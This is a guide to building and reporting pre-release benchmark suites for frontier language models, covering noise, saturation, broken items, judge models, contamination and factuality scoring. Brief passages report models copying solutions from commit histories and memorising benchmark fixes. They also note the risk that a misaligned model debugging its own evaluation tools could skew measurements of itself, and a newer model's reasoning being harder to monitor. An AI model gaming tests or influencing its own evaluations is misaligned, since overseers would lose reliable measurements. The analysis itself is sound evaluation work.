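# Designing a pre-release evaluation suite for a frontier language model: which benchmarks to combine and how to report them

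## What a pre-release suite is and which decisions it serves

A pre-release evaluation suite is the set of tests a developer runs on a new language model before releasing it. Each test, called a benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or tasks (items) with a rule for scoring the answers. For a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, the suite usually covers knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents, tasks that need tools, and safety. The developer publishes some of the scores at launch, on a launch page or in a system card, a longer document about the model's abilities and risks.

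Outside evaluators often test the model as well. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of this work. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards.

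### From one question to a published score

A question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, shows how the parts fit together. Lambert reproduces it in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on the later stages of model training. The question asks for US GDP per capita in 1850, in 2011 prices, and offers four answers: about $300, $3,000, $8,000 or $15,000.

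The evaluation harness is the software that administers the test. It places the question in a template, which may instruct the model to reason briefly and then end with a fixed sentence giving the letter of its answer. It sends this text to a checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model, then finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. This process is one trial, which scores 1 if the letter matches and 0 otherwise.

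A model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators usually run several trials per item and average the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 91.31% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard science questions. The score is averaged over five trials, which equals 904 correct answers in 990 attempts.

A model can answer correctly and still score 0, because the harness only recognizes answers in a particular format. Lambert cites research in which a formatting mismatch cut a model's score from 60% to nearly 0. The published score therefore depends on the template, the settings and the scoring code as well as the model.

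Other items need additional software to run or grade them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks at a computer's command line. A model that only produces text cannot do them without a scaffold, the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which it acts. (Many sources also call the scaffold a harness, which causes confusion.) When good answers can take too many forms for an answer key, a judge model grades the reply. OpenAI, for instance, used its own GPT-5.4 to grade rival models' answers on a health benchmark.

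The construct is the ability or tendency that a benchmark is meant to measure, and it has to be inferred from the score because nobody observes it directly. Lambert calls the GDP question "Internet trivia more than intelligence", though he adds that MMLU tracked the knowledge models picked up in their initial training quite well. A high MMLU score therefore supports a claim about recall, but a claim about intelligence would need further argument.

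### Four decisions, and the error each can bear

Developers use suites to choose among checkpoints, to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold, to check that it is no worse than its predecessor, and to tell buyers and the public what it can do. These purposes favor different benchmarks.

Choosing among checkpoints calls for tests that are cheap, fast and low in noise. *What is model evaluation about?*, OpenEvals' guidebook for people who train and test models, recommends testing intermediate checkpoints to make sure the model is still improving. But neighbouring checkpoints may differ by very little. While building the open model Olmo 3, Lambert and his colleagues measured how much scores varied when they repeated a test, using three runs on each of 14 models. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.25 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The standard deviation of the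 difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points for GPQA and 0.35 for MATH. A checkpoint that leads by one point on GPQA may therefore not be better, whereas a one-point lead on MATH is nearly three standard deviations. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. With ten runs, the standard deviation on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell to 0.29. Even a low-noise benchmark is no help, though, if every checkpoint already scores near the maximum.

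When developers test whether a model has reached a risk threshold, underestimating it is the more serious mistake. At the time of the Opus 4.6 release, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied stronger safeguards to defined levels of dangerous capability, and Anthropic used benchmarks mainly to rule those levels out. A model that fails an easier proxy task is very unlikely to have the full capability, but passing the task doesn't show that it does. The need to avoid underestimation also affects the choice of metric. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic reported pass@30, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in 30 attempts. If a model had a 10% chance of success per attempt, its ordinary score would be 10%, but its pass@30 would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Pass@30 is the better estimate of what an attacker who can keep trying could achieve with the model.

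Opus 4.6 scored roughly 100% on Cybench by that measure, and Anthropic concluded that its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. A similar problem arose with the threshold for automated AI research, which the policy defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could have ruled this out if the model had scored low enough, but its scores had roughly reached the cutoff. The company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could do that job with current or near-future scaffolds. That is much softer evidence than a benchmark score, but a more precise score on the same tasks would not have helped, because the tasks had become too easy to show whether the model could do the job.

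A check for regressions needs to test the old and new models on the same items with the same settings. The Opus 4.6 card shows how easily this comparison can go wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, a gap of half a problem, which is too small to count as a regression. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the score fell from 62.3% to 59.5%, but a footnote reports that Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% with its reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) set one step lower. Whether Opus 4.6 is worse than Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas therefore depends on which effort setting the customer uses.

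Benchmarks that are too easy to rank models can still be useful in this check. On the telecom part of τ²-bench, a simulated technical-support desk, the two models scored 98.2% and 99.3%. That difference is too small to justify choosing one over the other, but a fall to 90% would have been a clear warning. The check should also cover properties that rarely appear in a headline and that capability tests alone would miss. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 flagship model, reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in the company's tests than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

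Buyers want to know how well the model will do their work, what it will cost, and how it compares with the alternatives. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a company paying for the work, the time saved may matter more than the seven-point difference in score. Small differences in score matter least to buyers. Astra scored 74.1% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that a gap of about one point between two press releases is noise. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score at any effort level, so a customer who runs Astra at a lower setting may get lower scores.

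The public part of a suite can be long. The results on Astra's launch page fill 40 rows in nine groups, from computer use to abstract reasoning. Thirteen of those rows have no score for any other developer's model, so they are useful for following OpenAI's own progress but of little use to someone choosing a supplier. Anthropic's main summary table for Opus 4.6 has 11 rows, with many more results in the pages behind it. Lambert says that developers work to improve scores on about 50 prioritised evaluations and publish a subset. He also cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern agentic suite, in which models use tools over many steps, can cost more than $100,000.

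### When the runs happen

Testing starts well before the model is finished. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple checkpoints from the training process. Some had been through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which show what the model could do if it did not refuse. Anthropic tested the release candidate, the version it intended to ship, last.

Different snapshots were strong in different areas of risk, so Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot achieved in its risk assessment. Taking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upwards, which is sensible when the danger lies in underestimating risk. The same method would misrepresent a product, because the customer gets only one of those snapshots, so Anthropic used the final model for most of its other results.

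People then have to read the results. At Anthropic, specialist teams wrote a capabilities report, a separate team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. All of this has to happen between the arrival of a release candidate and the launch, and some tests cannot be sped up. For example, Anthropic ran each Terminal-Bench task 15 times, 1,335 trials in all, in three batches at different times so that temporary server conditions would not distort the average.

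Anthropic writes in the system card that it used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A misaligned model could in principle use that access to influence measurements of itself. Anthropic did not think the risk was significant in this case, because it considered its current training unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

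The second half of that reassurance is weaker than it looks, because if the model helped repair the evaluation tools, a clean result from those tools cannot fully establish that it repaired them honestly. Tests by outside groups are better evidence, and the card includes some from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others.

Haste also leads to ordinary errors. In the month after launch, Anthropic corrected several scores. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, an improved cheating detector found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes, and the best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The change is tiny, but it suggests that readers shouldn't rely on the decimals of a launch-day score.

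### The order of work

Two public guides set out the steps of an evaluation. On 30 January 2026 CAISI released a draft of the first, NIST AI 800-2, and announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton, argues that accuracy is a necessary but not sufficient objective, and that evaluators should decide at the first step whether to measure reliability too. There seems to be no final version of NIST AI 800-2 yet, and the second guide, from July 2026, still links to the initial draft.

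That second guide is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Its order is easiest to follow through an example. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is better at science than its rivals.

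The evaluator first writes down that purpose, because every later choice depends on it. In the Network's example of a hiring tool, one firm may care most about not missing good candidates and another about filtering out poor ones. The evaluator then defines the construct, here the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and notes what it leaves out, such as laboratory skill. The evaluator surveys the available benchmarks only after these steps. GPQA Diamond fits the construct, but the six models on Astra's launch page all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, so the evaluator has to check whether it can still separate them.

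The protocol comes after selection and fixes the items, prompts, settings and scoring. The Network wants the scoring to be identical for every model, but allows prompts to differ where the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Adjusting prompts and settings for that aim is called elicitation. An evaluator who tunes the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score will inflate the score, so the Network suggests keeping a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. On GPQA Diamond that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final result, each worth around two percentage points, when the six models score within 3.4 points of one another. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and with a benchmark this small it would probably be better to tune on other science questions and save all 198 for the score.

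The evaluator then writes the code, gives it a version number, tries it on a small subset and reads some of the transcripts before paying for the full run. A result far from the developer's published score may mean the company hosting the model has set it up badly. The Network also recommends preregistration, in which the evaluators agree on the experiments and even draft the report before they get access to the model. This seems especially valuable for pre-release work because it moves decisions out of the hurried last days.

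The Network gives only scattered advice on reporting. It recommends stating the purpose and the effort setting, and including a measure of uncertainty with each score. Its scope excludes the interpretation of results, agentic evaluations, adversarial attacks on safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. CAISI's draft covers agents and has a part on reporting, so the two guides work best together.

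Studies of uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, need their own guidance. In November 2026, CAISI published separate draft guidance for them, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes CAISI as recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

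## Checking a benchmark before it enters the suite

An evaluator should check four things about each shortlisted benchmark: whether it measures the ability it is meant to measure, whether its items and grading are correct, whether current models score low enough to leave room for improvement, and whether the answers were in those models' training data. The order matters because, for example, many broken items can lower scores and make a benchmark appear to have headroom.

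### Validity

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability the evaluator cares about. The usual starting point for checking this is *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), which scores 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with policymakers, developers and researchers. The criteria include defining the concept being tested, explaining how it was turned into a task, and reporting what a person and a random guesser would score. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion and 5 for mentioning the issue without dealing with it. The scores are based on the benchmark creators' own websites, papers and code, so a high score shows careful design and documentation but not that the items work.

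*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the link between the task and the claim. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. The benchmarks' creators had defined the ability being tested in 78.2% of cases, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and had given evidence of validity in only 53.4%. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

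Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as their worked example. Its creators recommended it for testing "informal reasoning ability", but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. The creators gave their model a calculator to reduce the role of arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would go further and let models answer with an expression for the scoring code to evaluate. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that a claim about logical reasoning needs more support.

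For any benchmark, an evaluator can write down the ability it is meant to measure, list the other abilities its items require, and test those separately where possible. The evaluator can also check where the items come from, since the source can limit what they test. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles large numbers.

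The evaluator should then try to pass the test without using the ability it is meant to measure. On a multiple-choice benchmark, this can mean hiding the questions and showing a model only the answer options. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score of 50% would mean that the model can work out many of the answers from the options alone. On a coding benchmark, it means looking for copies of the solution in the model's working environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes.

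A benchmark should stay out of the suite if nobody can say what it measures, or if a model can earn much of the score through a shortcut that the evaluator can't close. Often, narrowing the claim about what the benchmark measures is enough, as with GSM8K. This check may not show whether success on the test predicts success at work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, so for most of them that connection remains an assumption.

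### Correct items

Three audits in 2026 found serious errors in benchmarks that experts had already vetted. The first covered SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone and whether everything else still works. To build the set, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

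OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every one they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the fix that the model could not infer. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. For example, the original programmers fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

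The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered, so at least 82 of the 500 items (16.4%) are flawed. The rate for the whole set is probably well below 59.4%, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed. It may still be above 16.4%, because some of the 362 unaudited problems may have tests so lenient that a wrong fix passes.

If no model could pass the flawed items fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that scored 90% would have passed 450 items, at least 32 of them flawed. It might have memorized the original fixes in training, found them in its environment, or guessed the right function name, which is sometimes obvious. OpenAI called the flawed items "extremely difficult or impossible", so a very strong model might also solve some of them fairly. A score above 84% is therefore a reason to read the model's transcripts on the flawed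 items, but it doesn't prove memorization.

Scores below 84% can be inflated too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 percentage points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the Django software project might have added such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2.

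OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It then also audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final judgments and classed 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This lower figure seems to exclude tasks whose tests are too lenient, which OpenAI also classed as broken.

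The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests can explain only some of these passes, because the agents found lenient tests in about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. The other passes must come from lucky guesses, memory, copying, or tasks that the reviewers judged too harshly.

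FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, had a similar problem, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review raised the figure to 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 2026 fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same.

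If that is right, the errors did little harm to anyone choosing between models. They matter more when a score is compared with a risk threshold, because a wrong answer key makes a model look weaker than it is.

An evaluator who can't do a full audit should read the items that the strongest models fail, because wrong keys and overly strict tests tend to collect there. The evaluator should also read a random sample of the items those models pass, to look for lenient grading. If 60 randomly chosen items contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. The evaluator should also confirm that every item runs. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter Gradient Updates that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. As a rule, if the share of flawed items is larger than the gap between the models' scores, evaluators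 should not use the benchmark to rank those models until someone repairs it. Even a careful audit can miss errors, particularly in problems that few people can solve.

### Grading by a judge model

When a judge model does the grading, the evaluator has to test the judge too. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned up a set of Olympiad mathematics problems and gave 4,181 of them to five models. They had two judges grade the same answers: Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and the newer GPT-5 mini. The two judges ranked the models differently, with Gemini 3 Pro in first place only under GPT-5 mini. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another about 4 points higher.

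The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Leaving aside errors in the dataset, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases they examined, mostly because it marked equal answers as different when they were written differently. This rate applies only to disagreements, which made up about 8% of GPT-5's answers. Because the mathematicians examined only disagreements, they could not find cases where both judges made the same mistake.

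Fourteen of the 100 disagreements came from faults in the dataset that a better judge can't make up for, such as a wrong or incomplete reference answer. In one, the reference gave four pairs of numbers as the complete solution, while GPT-5 gave a formula that also covers other valid pairs, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 mini marked the formula wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct.

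To validate a judge, the evaluator samples answers from every model in the comparison, to questions at every level of difficulty. At least two experts grade the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names. After the experts settle their disagreements, the evaluator calculates how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Overall agreement can mislead because, if 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. A random sample of 100 such answers would also contain only about ten wrong ones, so the evaluator should add more wrong answers when estimating how often the judge accepts them.

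Let p be the true share of correct answers, r the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose two models both answer 90% of the questions correctly, and the judge never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 8% of one model's correct answers and 2% of the other's, it will report scores of 82.8% and 88.2%, a gap of 5.4 points caused entirely by the judge's errors. The evaluator should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each model, and replace the judge if the difference in error rates could explain the gap in scores. The evaluator should also repeat the validation for each new model, because the judge may grade its style of answer badly.

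### Headroom

A benchmark separates models best when they score near the middle of the scale. Suppose an improved model has twice the odds of solving each item, and all items are equally hard. If the old model scored 50%, its odds were 1 to 1, and doubling them to 2 to 1 raises the score to 66.7%. If the old model scored 95%, its odds were 19 to 1, and doubling them to 38 to 1 raises the score only to 97.4%. On a 198-question test like GPQA Diamond, the same improvement adds 33 correct answers for a model that starts at 50% and about five for one that starts at 95%.

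Random noise also shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the gain does. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 3.6 points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%. The gain from doubling the odds of a correct answer is therefore 4.7 times the standard error at 50%, but only 1.6 times at 95%. Gains also shrink near the bottom, where doubling the odds raises a score of 5% to just 9.5%. On a multiple-choice test, the bottom of the scale is the score from guessing, not zero.

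Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where the top models score near the benchmark's observed ceiling and their differences are too small to measure reliably. If the models bunch together well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. They measure how tightly the top scores cluster with an index:

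S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

When the gap is much smaller than the noise, R is near 0 and S is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index S of 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

This count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. For the six GPQA Diamond scores on Astra's launch page (92.6% to 96.0%), using the lowest in place of the fifth-best, the index is 0.86 (high) with the square root and 0.12 (low) with the actual number of items. When the researchers made this switch across the 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, although the ranking changed little. The index is therefore useful for comparing how saturated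 two benchmarks are, but no single value makes a good cutoff.

A simpler check is to compare the gap directly with the noise. The gap on GPQA Diamond is 3.4 points, but two single runs would need to differ by 4.6 points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Repeated trials and paired comparisons can detect smaller differences, but this benchmark can add little more to a ranking. It can still be used to check for regressions, just as a very hard benchmark can help rule out a dangerous capability when every model scores close to zero.

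Akhtar and colleagues found that small benchmarks and old ones tend to be more saturated. The link with size is partly built into their formula, which assigns more noise to small benchmarks. The link with age alone is weak and not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The rise in SWE-bench Pro scores to 80.3% in eight months suggests that evaluators should check headroom again before every release.

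Errors in a benchmark's items can make this check misleading. A model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified appears to have 19.1 points left to gain, but if the 82 flawed items are impossible to pass honestly, it can gain only 2.7 points.

### Contamination

Developers collect training data from the public web, which contains many benchmarks and their answers, so contamination can happen by accident. The most direct defense is an overlap filter, which searches the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. The developer then deletes the matching documents or drops the affected items from the test. Benchmark creators can make the search easier by putting a canary string, a unique code, in every file. But an overlap filter can miss paraphrases and translations, and a canary string doesn't help if someone copied the questions without it. Outsiders can't run the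 search unless the developer shares its training data.

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists deduplication among its methods for cleaning training data. Deduplication removes repeated documents, so alone it would still leave one copy of a leaked test. The card also includes the blocklists Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, two benchmarks for which it reports results with search enabled. A blocklist can stop a model from looking up answers during the test, but it doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

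Even a perfect overlap filter would not have prevented the `edit_only` problem. Release notes are ordinary documentation that developers have good reason to train on, and these happened to reveal what the hidden tests required.

A memorization filter tests the model instead of the data. The evaluator looks for items where the model can recite the answer or details it could not have worked out, then recalculates the score without those items. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced original fixes or details of the task descriptions for at least some tasks. When OpenAI ran its contamination checks on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer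 and milder cases, and no model recited a complete fix.

A model that can recite a benchmark item has seen it, but the recitation doesn't show how much this raised the model's score. A model that can't recite an item may still have seen it and benefited. Removing the flagged items can change the difficulty of the test, so the evaluator should remove the same items for every model and compare how far each score falls.

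Private test sets keep the items off the web. All but 12 of FrontierMath's problems are private, for example. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to a subset of the problems that other developers can't see. Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly than public ones, but only four of the 60 they studied were private, so this is weak evidence.

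The last method is to use items written after the model's training data ends. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 includes results on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, whose problems were new that year. A new set can also reveal contamination in an old one. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models scored significantly lower on new questions written to resemble GSM8K. The new questions might be harder, so evaluators should compare several models. If one model drops from 95% to 85% while another drops from 90% to 88%, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the first model's ten-point drop. This method fails if the "new" items rework old material, or if later stages of training used more recent data than the stated cutoff. The items also stop being new once the next model trains on them.

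An evaluator should not use a public benchmark to rank models if the models can recite many of its items, or if one model's score drops sharply on fresh questions. If only a few items are affected, the evaluator can reasonably report the score with and without them. Bean and colleagues describe a subtler problem that none of these methods can detect. When developers spend years trying to improve on the same benchmark, they settle on techniques that suit it, and scores can rise faster than the underlying ability even if no model saw a test item.

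## Knowledge, mathematics and long-context benchmarks

Most classic knowledge, mathematics and long-context benchmarks use text-only tasks that a program can grade and a human expert could finish within hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this format obsolete because the best models now do too well on it. The newsletter recommends dropping at least one of these restrictions by adding images, setting longer tasks, accepting answers that are hard to grade, or posing problems that no human has solved.

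Some benchmarks have held up better than others. OpenAI published these scores with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | – | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 73.2% |
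| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – | – |

Newer models have come out since then. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the main graphs from OpenAI's November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, and none is devoted to any of these three benchmarks. An evaluator should look up the latest scores before relying on the September ones.

### Knowledge

Knowledge benchmarks usually consist of short questions with one correct answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has about 12,000 such questions in 14 subjects. Each question has up to ten answer options instead of four, so random guessing scores only about 10%.

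GPQA Diamond consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer with a quick web search, so the set includes only those that experts in the field answered correctly and most skilled people from other fields got wrong, even with plenty of time and full web access.

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 specialist questions, some with images. Most require a short written answer, so a judge model compares the reply with the answer key. The organizers rejected questions that the leading models of 2024 could answer. The very low scores at launch were therefore partly a result of this selection and were a poor measure of how much those models knew overall.

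All three benchmarks measure accuracy, but a high score means something different on each. A high score on MMLU-Pro is evidence of broad academic knowledge. A high score on GPQA Diamond shows that the model can pick the right answers to graduate-level science questions, which is easier than producing them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model without tools has to rely on what it learned in training and on reasoning, while a model with web search can also look up facts it never learned, so its score partly measures how well it does research.

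Like GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro no longer separates the best models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both as legacy evaluations. But MMLU-Pro is large enough that its standard error is under 0.3 points at a score of 90%, so it can still detect a small loss of knowledge between two checkpoints. It can also rank smaller models that have more room to improve.

Humanity's Last Exam still separates some of the models in the table. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 7.8 points. With 2,500 questions, two single runs scoring around 60% must differ by about 2.7 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level. The three Claude models are within 1.4 points of one another, which is too close to rank them. The 7.8-point gap is informative only if both models had equally good search tools.

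Artificial Analysis has replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in its Intelligence Index, a composite score for comparing models. The version announced on 27 October uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Evaluators can report the two halves separately, which helps show why a model did badly. However, the smaller set gives noisier scores, so two models scoring near 60% on all 1,000 questions need to differ by about 4.3 points before the gap can be distinguished from chance.

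Another way to make easy questions more informative is to require the model to answer several related ones correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts, grouped in families of four, that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% of single prompts correctly, but scored 80.5–92.4% when they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly.

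Much of that fall comes from requiring four correct answers at once. A model with a 97% chance of success on each prompt would get all four right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴) if its errors were independent. The stricter score separates the models more, but it is noisier because the 544 prompts form only 136 families. At a score of around 86%, the standard error for one pass through the families is about three percentage points. Since 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, the result measures how reliably models read images more than what they know.

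### Factuality and the option to decline

Accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so guessing when unsure never lowers a model's score and sometimes raises it. But these guesses can do users serious harm, because a confident wrong answer looks just like a correct one.

A factuality test can correct this by letting the model decline to answer and by subtracting points for mistakes. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and each scores +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining:

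| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 45 | 22% |

Model A has higher accuracy, either because it knows slightly more or because its guesses were luckier. Model B gives a quarter as many wrong answers and has more than twice the net score. The last column shows, of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. For Model B, that is 10 out of 45.

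The size of the penalty determines when a model should answer. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score from answering = p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and declining scores 0, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is greater than k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. With no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, the model should always answer. To do well on the penalized test, a model has to know facts and judge how likely it is to be right. The prompt should state the penalty if the evaluator wants to test that judgment. If it doesn't, the test measures the model's default tendency to answer or decline, which may be closer to what customers see.

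Two models can have similar accuracy but very different hallucination rates. On AA-Omniscience, its factuality benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% and GPT-6 Astra a rate of 51%, while Astra's accuracy was only 4 points higher. Suppose Sol had answered 50 of every 100 questions correctly and Astra 54. Sol would have given wrong answers to 46 of the remaining 50, and Astra to about 23 of the remaining 46. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would have missed most of this improvement.

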